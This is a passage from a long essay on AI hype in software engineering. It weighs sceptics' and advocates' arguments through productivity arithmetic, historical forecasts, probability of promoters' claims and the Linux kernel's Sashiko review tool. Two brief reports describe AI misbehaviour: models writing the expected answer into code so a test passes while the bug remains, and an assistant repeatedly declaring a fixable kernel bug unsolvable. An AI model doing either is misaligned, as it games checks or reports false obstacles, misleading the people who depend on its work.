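# Objections to AI hype in software engineering and the case for judging tools by demonstrated benefit

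## What the sceptical programmers object to

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces text or code in answer to a request. Programmers first used LLMs as autocomplete in their editors, then through chat windows, and more recently as coding agents, which work in steps by themselves, reading and editing files, running commands and tests, and trying again. Programmers use LLMs to write new code, review code (check a proposed change to a program before accepting it), refactor (reorganise code without changing what it does), find bugs, and search other people's code. Many experienced programmers use these tools but disagree with people who conclude from the tools' successes that programmers will soon be obsolete.

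Programmers can object to AI hype and still like the tools. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a post by a computer science teacher, begins, "I use Claude Code every day, and I love it," referring to Anthropic's coding agent. The teacher grants that "the machine genuinely writes the code now", which no earlier tool managed, but still expects the forecast of "no more programmers" to fail, because somebody has to decide exactly what a program should do and answer for that decision. Dave Thomas, who co-wrote the 2001 Agile Manifesto, makes a similar argument in *ai coding is based on a faulty premise* (2025). He often lets AI complete his code and look up how libraries work, and he calls it "a world-changing tool", but he is distressed by companies that want to use it to get rid of developers.

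### Three claims in one position

The position contains three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Some sceptical programmers distrust the people who make the forecast. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, describes himself as an early adopter who has built products on LLMs and is "not anti-AI", but he objects to a story "pushed by token sellers" (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers). The programmer Stephen Diehl, in *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, an essay from about August 2025, blames podcasters and influencers more than engineers. A seller can still be right, so distrust is at most a reason to look for other evidence.

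Doubting extrapolation means doubting that a tool's performance on one task shows how well it will do another task, a whole job, or the same task in future. Someone can accept every reported success and still have this doubt.

The sceptics ask for demonstrated benefit, which means measuring a gain on real work, comparing it with a stated alternative, and counting the effort of checking and repair. In his April 2026 essay *Let's talk about LLMs*, James Bennett places the burden of proof on whoever claims that LLMs are revolutionary. He does not accept programmers' own impressions as proof, and points to a trial by the evaluator METR in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

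Code review shows why the costs have to go into the sum. Suppose a program contains 40 bugs, and a review tool files 50 reports, of which 20 describe real bugs. Precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Recall, the share of the existing problems that the tool finds, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the tool had filed only five reports, all correct, its precision would have been perfect and its recall 12.5%. Neither number is a benefit yet. If a programmer needs ten minutes to check a report, the 50 reports cost 500 minutes, which is 25 minutes for each real bug. Whether that is a bargain depends on how long the programmer would have needed to find the same bugs some other way. (Recall is also hard to measure outside an invented example, since nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains.)

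### Objections of another kind

People often confuse this position with others that lead to different conclusions. The blog post *Talking About LLMs* divides criticism into three kinds: that LLMs are bad at what their makers claim they can do, that companies build and deploy them unethically, and that they harm the environment. It notes that critics tend to shift between these, and that defenders often answer a different criticism from the one just made. It also argues that the ethical and environmental complaints are irrelevant unless the tools work badly, which seems wrong. Brett Codes' *I'm done using AI* (2026) describes how a programmer with 20 years' experience used the tools in earnest for a year, then stopped because of what they do to the environment, to society and to his own mental health. None of those reasons depends on the tools failing, and he might well have more to object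 to if they worked better.

Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) objects on other grounds in *Programming Isn't Special*. He argues that programming is art, even when it is as mundane as advertising copy, and that people should not use AI to produce art. He disputes the reply that a tool must be acceptable if it gets a functional job done. A careful trial showing that agents double a team's output would seriously weaken Bennett's objection but not Lefkowitz's.

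A programmer can also admire the tools and still dislike using them. In *AI ambivalence*, Nolan Lawson (2025) describes trying Claude Code after avoiding such tools for years. He found its ability to answer questions about a large codebase, or to refactor every place that calls a given function, "utterly gobsmacking". But he hates using it, and checking AI-generated code for bugs makes him feel like a babysitter. He admits that he can no longer argue strongly that the tools aren't useful.

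A stricter view does concern how well the tools work. In *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer*, purplesyringa (2026) refuses to use LLMs because tests, LLM reviews and proof tools can together make code "99% right", but this programmer cares about the remaining one per cent. No average gain could meet that standard. The sceptic who uses AI daily accepts errors if the tools still bring a net benefit after counting the work of fixing them.

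### From one task to another, and to a whole job

Extrapolation involves three steps: from one task to another, from a task to a job, and from the present to the future. Any one of these can fail even if the other two hold.

Sceptics want evidence task by task because a model that does one task well may fail at another that a person with the same skill would find easy. Diehl reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could find a single typo in hundreds of thousands of lines of code but went round in circles when asked to replace one piece of text with another. That is one user's impression of a model from 2025, and newer models may have closed that gap. Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as a test suite, compiler or proof checker, that tests whether a result is right without human judgement. An agent can use such a check to correct itself, so success on these tasks is weak evidence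 about tasks without one. Passing a check also doesn't guarantee that the result is right. Diehl complains that models told to repair a program that failed a test would sometimes just write the expected answer into the code, so that the test passed and the fault stayed.

The step from a task to a job is open to arithmetic. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a programmer's week, and that a tool makes the writing five times faster. The whole week's work then speeds up by

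1 / (0.7 + 0.3/5) = 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.32 times.

If a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding, a tool that makes coding five times faster cuts those 12 hours to 2.4 and leaves the other 28 unchanged. Even if code appeared instantly, the week's work would get done only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which says that if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

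The 30% figure is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Bennett recalls an old scheduling guideline that allots only one-sixth of a software task to coding, which would cap the overall speedup at 1.2 times. He would not be surprised if his own week looked like that, but he has not tracked it, and he rejects untracked impressions when enthusiasts offer them as evidence.

The formula also leaves out any work the tool creates. Bennett quotes the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale on a change that an AI writes in three minutes instead of 30. The programmer can spend the 27 minutes saved on reviewing it, or pass it unread to a colleague, who will still take five hours to get to it and will also be annoyed. If faster coding adds five hours of checking to the 40-hour week, the gain falls from 1.32 to about 1.13.

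One reply is that tools could also take over parts of the other 70%, such as testing, review and planning, which would raise the limit.

| What the tools speed up | Hours for the same work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, five times | 30.4 | 1.32 |
| Coding, to no time at all | 28 | 1.43 |
| Coding five times, everything else twice | 16.4 | 2.44 |
| Everything, five times | 8 | 5 |

Some programmers describe their work moving down this table. In *I don't write code anymore*, Jason McCreary (2026) reports that in late 2025 he let AI write only tedious snippets, and he read every line. In early 2026 he wrote the tests himself and had AI write code to pass them. By spring AI was writing the tests too, and by October it was also reviewing the changes and he barely looked at code. He gives no measurements, so his account does not demonstrate a benefit in the sceptics' sense, but it is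 good evidence that the share of the week open to the tools can grow a great deal within a year. The remaining items on Bennett's list of where his own time goes mostly involve talking to people: finding out what they want, turning it into a specification, and getting their reactions to a prototype. Thomas thinks this part resists automation because people do not know what they want. They ask for a solution to the need they perceive, and a developer's skill lies in working out with them what the need is. The real disagreement is about whether an agent could hold that conversation, and the arithmetic has no bearing on it.

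The arithmetic also doesn't show that jobs are safe. A 1.32-fold gain in speed means that the same work takes 24% fewer hours. An employer with a fixed amount of work could therefore cut nearly a quarter of its programmers' time. That would be far from making programmers obsolete, but it would still be very bad for some of them. If cheaper software makes customers want more of it, however, employers could need more programming time instead.

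### Essential and accidental difficulty

This simple calculation is related to an argument that programmers have known for 40 years. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1987) divided the difficulties of building software into two kinds. Essential difficulties are part of the nature of software. Programmers must work out a precise and intricate set of interlocking concepts and make it fit the institutions and other systems around it. Accidental difficulties arise only from the way software is produced at a given time. Bennett's example is having to manage a computer's memory by hand, which many programming languages now do automatically.

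Brooks held that the big advances of the past, such as high-level languages, had removed accidental difficulties, and that this limited further gains. The hard part, he wrote, is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". Removing accidental difficulties alone could bring a tenfold gain only if they made up at least nine-tenths of the work, and he doubted that they did. So he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. "Skepticism is not pessimism," he wrote, and he expected many improvements, pursued with discipline, to yield a tenfold gain together.

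Accidental difficulty, in Brooks's sense, is not the same as typing code. Programmers do some design while coding, and much of the work outside coding, such as waiting for a build, is accidental. An LLM could therefore leave the essential difficulty untouched and still affect far more than the 30%.

Bennett applies Brooks's argument to LLMs and says he is committed "on theoretical grounds" to the view that they cannot bring a tenfold gain in productivity. In mature fields, he would be surprised if removing every remaining accidental difficulty even doubled it. He also cites two industry reports that advocates of LLM coding often send him, one from the research programme DORA and one from CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests software. He reads both as showing that teams which produce more code with AI also see more breakage. He says his argument is "not the same as arguing that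 LLMs are necessarily useless", and he expects incremental gains.

The best reply to Brooks predates the present tools. Dan Luu (2020), in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, argues that nobody can estimate the accidental share, because the worst accidental difficulties stop people from attempting a task at all. His own job involved querying an enormous store of performance data. That task would have been absurd in 1986, so no estimate made then could have included the effort that later tools saved. He puts the essential part of such work today at no more than 1%. Luu also reviews the tools that Brooks considered nearly exhausted, including programming languages and faster hardware, and finds large later gains in each. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's 1,400 Windows 2000 developers could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, largely because they lacked better version control,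 the software that tracks changes to code.

Luu's percentages are his own estimates, and many of his examples combine decades of separate improvements, which Brooks allowed for by limiting his prediction to a single development. But Luu's main point holds. Brooks's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a guess about work as people knew it at the time. Anyone who uses the argument now, including Bennett, has to defend a new guess about work today.

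### Earlier promises, and the step from now to later

Promises of programming without programmers are about as old as the profession. The designers of the business language COBOL, in 1959 and 1960, wanted it to resemble English so that more people could program. In *THE LAST ONE* (1981), the magazine writer David Tebbutt introduced a British product of that name as a program which "could become the last one ever written by a human being". The user chose from menus, described the files and sketched the steps. The Last One asked questions to fill the gaps, and after five or six minutes it produced a program, usually of 100 to 200 lines. Tebbutt called the results "absolutely bug free". He added that if a program did not work, the cause would be a fault of logic in the user's design, which is a simple form of Brooks's distinction. He also expected the software market to grow enough that new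 opportunities would more than replace any lost coding jobs. A short note in the journal *Work Study*, *The last one* (1999), asked whether anyone remembered the product and blamed hype for its disappearance.

The same years brought fourth-generation languages, in which a user specifies a result, such as a sales report, and the computer works out the steps. Simon Willison (2025), in *Application development without programmers*, quotes the preface of James Martin's 1982 book of that title, which predicted that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Martin was right about computers, since spreadsheets and packaged software soon let millions of people use them without writing a program. But the profession did not disappear. According to the US figures in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, there were roughly 700,000 "computer programmers" and as many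 "software developers" in 2000. By 2019, programmers, who in these statistics write code to somebody else's design, had fallen to 425,000, while developers, who also work out the design, had risen to 1.71 million. The teacher calls such forecasts half right, because the narrow job shrank while the work as a whole grew. Some of the shift may reflect only a change in job titles, which the figures cannot separate from a change in the work, but the combined total rose by about half.

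This record is a fair reason to be wary of the next forecast, but a weaker reason to think it false. The Last One needed its user to supply the design step by step, whereas a coding agent can start from a description in ordinary language. Sceptics criticise enthusiasts for extrapolating from a rising line on a chart, but it is also extrapolation to argue that the promise will fail again because it failed before, or that a tool will always fail because it fails today. Brooks extrapolated in this way when he considered "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, and found it hard even to imagine how it could spread from a few tidy cases to ordinary software. Programmers like McCreary now generate programs this way. Diehl mocked the enthusiasts' predictions, but he also predicted that a language model would not be writing secure Linux kernel modules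 "anytime soon", and gave no measurement to support it.

Bennett argues that people who say the newest models have changed everything said the same about earlier models, and must have been wrong each time, or they would not need to say it again. This is a fair reply to someone who announced the same final revolution every six months. It does not work against a claim of steady improvement, because each new model can be a real advance on the last without any of them being the decisive leap. A record of exaggeration is a reason to trust the speaker less, but the new model's capability still has to be tested.

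He also considers what follows if he is wrong, and thinks a programmer who waits will lose little. A true revolution would have to remove essential difficulty. Much of the skill of directing today's LLMs consists of specifying and designing software, so the revolution would make that skill obsolete too. The practices that help teams get value from LLMs, such as thorough tests and small changes, are worth having whichever side is right about the future. But the case for waiting depends on the gains arriving all at once. If they arrive in stages, as they did for McCreary, a programmer who waits goes without them in the meantime.

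## Is distrust of promotion a good reason? Thomas Ptacek's essay and the dispute after it

Distrust of promoters is hard to apply to Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, an essay that circulated widely among programmers in June 2025, because Ptacek is hardly a typical promoter. He has shipped software since the mid-1990s, thinks executives who order their staff to use LLMs are making a strategic mistake, and admits he has no idea whether the world will be better off. He also says his sceptical friends are smarter than he is, but he thinks that, "out of spite", they are doing work by hand that LLMs already do better.

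### What Ptacek argues

Ptacek complains that sceptics judge by outdated tools. In his view, someone who gave up on LLMs six months earlier, or who pastes code from a chat window into an editor, has not tried the coding agents that serious users run. He also points to agents when people worry that LLMs "hallucinate", for instance by calling functions that don't exist. The compiler rejects the invented function and the agent corrects it, though this works only for mistakes that an automatic check can catch.

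Ludicity, a consultant, replied to Ptacek the same month in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, asking why enthusiasts sounded just as excited six months earlier about tools they now disown. Glyph Lefkowitz made a similar complaint in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*. He says people who get a bad result from a free model are told they should have paid for one, people who used ChatGPT are told they should have used Claude, and people who used a chatbot are told they should have used an agent. He asks which configuration would let anyone make a definite claim about these tools.

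Both complaints are fair. A failure with a 2024 chatbot is poor evidence about a 2025 agent, and even poorer evidence about a 2026 one. But if every failure is blamed on the user's choice of tool and every success is credited to the technology, no trial can count against the technology. Naming the model, the tool and the task before the trial starts avoids this problem. Lefkowitz was not well placed to run such a trial, since he admitted to "woefully little experience" with the tools and a strong negative bias. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, answered him in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025). Ronacher had once been less positive too, and he attributed his "astonishingly positive" results to having learned over time how to use the tools.

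Ptacek's argument about responsibility is simpler. "You've always been responsible for what you merge to main," he writes, main being the shared version of a program. Programmers should therefore read AI-written code as they would read a colleague's. He went through it line by line himself, and edited almost everything before accepting it. This is a good answer to people who say that nobody knows what the code does, but the reading takes time, and he doesn't measure it. He describes programmers who set 13 tasks for their agents before breakfast and later throw out three of the results, send five back with comments and accept five. Someone still has to look at all 13. (The numbers are an illustration and not a record of anybody's work.)

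The reassurance also depends on people continuing to read the code, and some leading advocates have since changed their minds about that. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, wrote in July 2026 that looking at the code is "suboptimal and often pointless" for a programmer who controls the ideas behind it. He argues that nobody can review 5,000 lines a day and that the time is better spent on design and testing. He still checks all the AI-written code that goes into Redis, out of respect for its users, but he expects the newest models to find more errors in it than he will. Under this approach somebody still answers for the program, as Ptacek's principle requires, but not by reading the code, as he described. A sceptic who accepted AI-written code in 2025 because an expert would read it may reasonably ask whether testing catches the errors that reading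 used to catch.

Ptacek's boldest claim is that progress on LLMs "could halt today" and they would still be the second most important development of his career. He doesn't care whether they will ever match humans in general intelligence. "Things either work or they don't," he says, whatever Nvidia's chief executive says. He describes feeding system logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o during an outage at work. Within seconds, it found corrupted storage data on a machine that his team had been complaining about for months.

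Nearly all of this concerns present use. Ptacek does say of the future that LLMs "really might displace many software developers" and that the facts will soon make mockery of the tools untenable. But he doesn't argue that programmers will be obsolete, and he says that even the heaviest serious users still supply judgement and direction. A programmer who uses AI daily but rejects the forecast of obsolescence could accept almost all of the essay.

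Such a programmer might dispute the size of the gain. Ptacek relies here on a friend who feels that he is "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues without AI stand still, and who Ptacek says has "no reason to lie". Ludicity replies that people also say false things because they are excited or confused. He had spoken to more than 150 professionals in about a year, and none of those who made him feel slow did so because of their AI tools. One acquaintance told him about an agent that spent five hours failing to fix some tests. These are also anecdotes, collected by a known critic, but he is right that honest people can misjudge productivity.

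### How much a promoter's word is worth

To judge a promoter's claim, a listener needs to know how likely the promoter would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before hearing from a promoter, a programmer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent can fix most bugs of a certain kind. Suppose a promoter would claim that it can with probability 0.9 if this were true and 0.6 if it were false. Of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. Promoters would make 18 of the true ones and 48 of the false ones, so the chance that a claim they make is true is 18 out of 66, or about 27%.

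Now suppose the programmer picks some bugs and tries the agent on them. If a true claim passes this trial with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1, 16 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones will pass. A claim that passes has a 16 in 24 chance of being true, or about 67%.

| What the programmer observes | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if it is false | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 20% |
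|---|---|---|---|
| A promoter makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The promoter stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| A demonstration succeeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| A demonstration fails | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| A promoter tries ten times and shows one success | about 1 | 0.65 | 28% |

How much each piece of evidence should change the estimate depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the promotion and 8 for the demonstration. Promotion is therefore weak evidence for a claim. It would count against the claim only if promoters were more likely to make it when it was false, and even a shameless seller is usually happy to say true things that help sales. A sceptic can leave the estimate roughly where it was before the sales pitch, but has no reason to lower it.

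Hearing the claim from more promoters doesn't necessarily make it more likely to be true. If ten promoters each judged it independently, hearing it from all of them would raise its probability to about 94%, but if nine were only repeating the tenth, the probability would stay at 27%. People who sell similar products or read one another's posts are probably closer to the second case.

The last row of the table deals with selected demonstrations. In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (2026), Lefkowitz says that if he tells people they will lose money on average at a slot machine, a picture of a jackpot is no evidence against him. A video of an agent's best run is similarly weak evidence. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so a success picked from ten is hardly better evidence than an advertisement. To judge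 the agent from the video, the viewer has to know how many attempts there were.

A demonstration also supports only the claim it tests. Suppose the claim is that programmers will be obsolete within ten years, again with a starting probability of 20%. A good bug-fixing agent would probably exist either way, say with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The same successful trial then raises the claim's probability only to 24%.

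The starting figure is also open to argument. Sceptics often base theirs on earlier waves of promotion. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* recalls that the technology journalist Casey Newton conceded that the sceptics had been right about cryptocurrency. Someone who gives that record less weight might start at 50%, in which case the promotion alone would raise the figure to 60% and the demonstration alone would raise it to 89%. But repeated demonstrations shrink this disagreement. After two independent successes, the person who started at 20% is at 94% and the one who started at 50% is at 98%.

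### Other people's demonstrations

By early 2026 the advocates had more results to cite. In January Sanfilippo's *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* described four jobs done "in hours instead of weeks". Claude Code helped him add support for international characters and a testing framework to a small text-editing library. It tracked down intermittent, timing-related failures in the Redis tests. In five minutes it wrote a 700-line library that ran a type of language model about 15% slower than the standard software. In 20 minutes or less it reproduced his recent changes to the internals of Redis. He concluded that for most projects writing the code oneself is "no longer sensible", except for fun.

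Sanfilippo chose the four jobs himself and doesn't list any failures, so the warning about jackpots applies. But they are better evidence than a promoter's assurance, because they are specific and he is well able to judge the results. The last job can also be compared with his own earlier work. The 20 minutes don't include the design, though, because he gave the agent the design document he had written for that earlier work. He had already done much of what Fred Brooks called the essential part before the agent did the coding.

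He tells doubters to test the tools "with weeks of work", and to try again every few months if that fails. Willison (2026) praised the essay and added that developers who let others persuade them that AI isn't useful run a real risk to their careers. That risk is a reason to test the tools, but it doesn't affect the result.

A demonstration is more convincing when the person running it expected it to fail. *The Day the Skeptic Blinked* (Balić, 2025) describes how Kenton Varda, a sceptical engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to build a library for OAuth, a standard way of letting one program act for a user in another. Varda found the code surprisingly good and credited the combination of a fast machine and human expertise. The project's change history is public, so others can inspect the work without trusting him. Glyph read the history and accepted the project as a data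 point, though he wondered whether the model had seen many similar libraries in training. He also objected to the work itself, finding the thought of working that way "nauseating" even if it was efficient.

In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi Grimm describes himself as a reluctant user. He is troubled by the industry's side effects and has had to untangle bad code that agents wrote for other people. But he says that over the past year he has delivered more code than he ever thought possible, some of it among the most robust he has written, by using close review, strict tests and automatic quality checks. The argument reminds him of the 2000s, when programmers insisted that nobody really practised test-driven development (writing tests before the code), even though he was doing it every day.

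If Grimm's account is accurate, it is a counterexample to the claim that "no one is really getting value from these tools", which he calls "principled myopia". It does not refute the claim that the average user or organisation is worse off for using them, and Grimm accepts reports that many organisations see no return. A colleague suggested to him that some organisations are set up in ways that make success impossible, as some were for test-driven development. That could well be true, but it can explain away any failure unless someone says in advance which organisations will fail.

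### Can programmers trust their own trials?

Sanfilippo advises people to find out for themselves. In *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, a condensed version of a longer 2025 essay, Baldur Bjarnason argues that they can't. He says the tools trigger biases that cloud their users' judgement. Their results also vary so much that one person's experience reveals little about their effect on an organisation, just as taking a drug yourself doesn't show how it affects a population. He doesn't think research can settle the question either, because most productivity research is poor and the institutions that produce it have bought into the bubble. Peers and experts, he adds, are likely to be biased as well. He concludes that the rational course is to wait until the bubble bursts.

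Programmers objected to the original essay in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. Simon Willison pointed out that an essay about how easily people fool themselves came from an outspoken sceptic, and suggested that Bjarnason ask whether he was fooling himself. Others thought the argument would rule out far too much. Research comparing programming languages, for example, is also thin and disputed, but programmers still have to choose one. One commenter recommended making a careful assessment and proceeding cautiously instead of waiting for scientific confirmation.

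Bjarnason is right that people are bad at judging their own speed with these tools, as the METR trial found. But a programmer who tries a tool can still check things that don't depend on feelings, such as whether a failing test now passes or whether a bug has come back a month later. Bjarnason's comparison with drugs also suggests a better way to measure speed. The programmer could toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and record the time taken, including any repairs. The result would hold only for that programmer's own work, but that is often what the programmer wants to know. Glyph asks for less than a controlled trial, only that people who report their experiences explain how they allowed for the known biases and measure what they can.

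The more serious problem is how Bjarnason treats other people's evidence. If the bubble makes favourable reports equally likely whether or not the tools work, the ratio in the worked example is 1, and no favourable report can change his mind. He doesn't say what would. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026) he writes that his view of the technology is roughly what it was four years earlier, and that only his view of the industry has hardened. Many of his reasons concern harms that better code would not address, such as damage to education and abusive images in training data. But he also calls the output "grossly mediocre", and after four years of rapid change in the technology, that judgement needs new evidence.

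### A diagnosis that fits both sides

John Allsopp offers a psychological explanation for verdicts like this in *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions*, published by Web Directions in March 2026. He borrows it from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that sciences sometimes replace their basic assumptions wholesale, and that accomplished practitioners resist because their expertise depends on the old ones. Allsopp sees experienced programmers doing the same when they explain away results that don't fit, hold AI to standards they never applied to other tools, and question the credentials of people who report success. In his view, once they have argued in public that the tools don't work, backing down becomes harder and harder.

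Some of this is fair, since Allsopp regularly meets engineers who dismiss the tools based on a trial at least six months old. But every item on his list also fits some enthusiasts. They can explain away failures by blaming the prompt or the model, and demand controlled trials from critics while accepting a good anecdote from a friend. They can also dismiss critics for lacking experience with agents, as Allsopp himself comes close to doing, and they too have made public commitments. Allsopp treats heated language as a sign that people are defending threatened beliefs, but it was Ptacek who called his friends nuts, and Willison (2025) thought his frustrated tone perfectly captured the experience of arguing for LLMs.

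Resistance would be weak evidence even if only sceptics showed it. Kuhn's main examples are revolutions that succeeded, so they all include experts who were wrong to resist. Experts also resist ideas that deserve to fail, but nobody remembers those as revolutions. Historians are also cautious about the label, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* lists as an open question whether calling something a revolution usually shows a poor understanding of the history. Finally, explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false.

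Allsopp makes a better argument when he leaves psychology aside. He disputes the claim that faster coding matters little because coding was never the bottleneck. He says teams plan so carefully because building the wrong thing used to be expensive. If building becomes cheap, they can try ten designs and see which ones work. This is a serious reply to the calculation that capped the gain from faster coding, because that calculation assumed the rest of the week would stay the same. It also bears on Dave Thomas's point that customers don't know what they want, since a working prototype is one of the best ways to find out. A team could measure how much time this approach saves.

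### Interests on both sides

People other than sellers also have something to gain. Ptacek published his essay on the blog of his employer, Fly.io, which rents out computing capacity that agents can use. Grimm discloses at the end of his essay that he is building a course on coding agents. Allsopp quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that commercial pressure leaves his company no time for merely feeling productive, and that the tools make it much more productive. Allsopp expects the reply that Amodei "would say that", and points out that Anthropic built a product called Cowork in ten days, almost entirely with its own tools. This example is more informative than Amodei's assurance, but showing a gain would also require an estimate of how long Cowork would have taken to build without those tools.

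Sceptics have interests too. Bjarnason sells a self-published book on the risks of generative AI, as Make Me CTO's *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* mentions. Ludicity's consultancy sells "sound engineering practices". Experienced programmers earn their living from a skill that would lose value if machines had it. In the Hacker News thread, Ptacek suggested that senior programmers who worry aloud about juniors' jobs may be protecting their own, because a manager forced to choose could cut the expensive veteran instead.

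Critics can also have financial reasons to stop criticising AI. In *Baldur Bjarnason talks frankly about the cost of writing critically about AI*, Ben Werdmuller reports that Bjarnason called the financial effect of writing his book "brutal". Werdmuller has also noticed that his own critical posts lose him subscribers. Ludicity says that he could be a millionaire within two years if he agreed every time a client asked for AI. The same sceptic can fear for a profession and stand to profit by changing sides, so listing motives doesn't settle which way that person's judgement leans.

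Knowing someone's interests is most useful when they speak against them. Sanfilippo says that he doesn't want AI to succeed economically, yet reports that it has changed programming permanently. Ludicity grants that AI shipping any code at all is far beyond what he thought possible in 2018. Spending can be similarly informative. Lefkowitz took executives' orders to use AI as a sign that most people wouldn't bother with it otherwise, but Ronacher recalls that employees at his company, Sentry, were already claiming AI subscriptions on expenses before management began funding it. He also knows people outside the technology industry who pay for AI themselves and hide it from their employers. They evidently believe that it helps them, though they could be as wrong about their own speed as anyone else.

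## Code review in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and divides memory and hardware among all the other programs. It has more than 35 million lines of code, and its maintainers accept more than 85,000 changes a year, according to Google figures that Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel*. Developers email each proposed change, called a patch, to a public mailing list, where others review it before a maintainer accepts it. In March 2026 an AI system called Sashiko began reviewing patches too. Its reviews and many of the developers' replies are public, so outsiders can check how useful it is.

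### Torvalds on hype and usefulness

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decision on what goes into the kernel, has no AI tool to sell. The Linux Foundation, which employs him, owns the AI tool Sashiko but gives it away. In June 2025, few people expected AI to matter much to the kernel. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) noted that nobody was yet reporting AI-written memory-management code, though Corbet thought LLMs might help "on the edges of the kernel project".

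Late that year, Torvalds said he hated the hype around AI. He was more hopeful about the technology itself, but wanted it more for maintaining code than for writing it.

By May 2026 Torvalds was angry at people who announce that "99% of our code is written by AI". He argued that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, had already made programmers 1,000 times more productive, and guessed that AI might make them 10 times more productive. The comparison makes AI look less revolutionary, but it still allows for a tenfold gain, which James Bennett, following Fred Brooks, thinks LLMs cannot bring.

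*Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an argument over Sashiko that broke out in July. Torvalds replied, in a message that Willison reproduces, that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who objected could start their own version or walk away. He granted that AI's usefulness might not have been clear a year earlier, but said it was "no longer in question" and that anyone who doubted it "clearly hasn't actually used it".

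That last remark doesn't apply to Sashiko's best-known critic, who had used it from its first days. Usefulness is also a lower standard than demonstrated benefit, because a tool can be useful to the person who runs it and still take up more of other people's time than it saves.

In August 2026, Torvalds used AI to track down a bug that made a graphics driver treat reserved memory on the card as free. He had to start the machine 18 times to find a one-line fix, according to Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*. Torvalds wrote that the AI did "much of the grunt-work", adding debugging code and analysing the results. But several times it also called the problem unsolvable and suggested just writing a report. He kept pushing, and eventually let it write the description of the fix. This is one session with no comparison, so nobody knows how long he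 would have needed alone. He did have to keep the AI going, though a later model might need less pushing.

Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, writes that Torvalds has consistently regarded AI as no different from any other tool. He did keep to that principle, but his confidence that the tool worked changed over these months, as did the range of work he used it for. He never forecast the end of programmers, and in May he was annoyed with people who talk as if it had already happened.

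### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer who also helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, announced the system in *Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026). Google pays for the computing. Sashiko is Japanese for a kind of stitching that reinforces worn cloth.

Sashiko watches the mailing lists for new patches and tries to apply each one to a copy of the kernel. This can fail if the patch builds on changes that are not in that copy. When it succeeds, the system examines the patch in 11 stages, which the documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists. Seven of them look for problems from different angles:

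- whether the change makes sense as a design;
- whether the code does what its description promises;
- whether it follows the right path when something goes wrong;
- whether it releases the memory and other resources it takes;
- whether parts that run at the same time can interfere with each other;
- whether an attacker could exploit it;
- whether it handles the hardware correctly.

The remaining stages filter the results. Sashiko merges duplicates, then compares the concerns it raised with those it dismissed. Suppose a patch makes a function exit early without releasing a lock, so that other parts of the kernel would wait forever. The pass that checks locking may raise this as a bug, while another pass may have dismissed it because the calling code releases the lock afterwards. Sashiko keeps the concern only if the code supports it. It then verifies the remaining concerns, estimates how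 severe each one is, and writes a polite email with comments next to the relevant lines.

General programming knowledge isn't enough to review kernel code, because the kernel's subsystems have different customs. Sashiko therefore adds guidance for each subsystem to the model's instructions, building on a collection that the kernel developer Chris Mason started. Gushchin recommends a short list of things that are hard to grasp from the code, and thinks long documentation may do harm.

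The severity estimate can determine who is told about a problem. The day after the launch, Gushchin suggested either emailing only reviews that reveal serious bugs, such as memory corruption or crashes, or sending every review to the patch's author and copying in maintainers only for serious concerns. He promised not to email any subsystem whose maintainers hadn't agreed to it. He also said Mason's instructions had leaned towards avoiding false alarms, which meant missing real bugs.

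Mitchell describes how Google had reorganised the process by November. A planning stage now chooses which specialist checks a patch needs and how much computing to use for each. Up to seven checks run in parallel, and each reports the possible problems it found and those it ruled out. A lead verifier accepts the clear bugs and sends the uncertain ones to separate agents, which examine every place where the kernel calls the code in question.

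### What the benchmark measures

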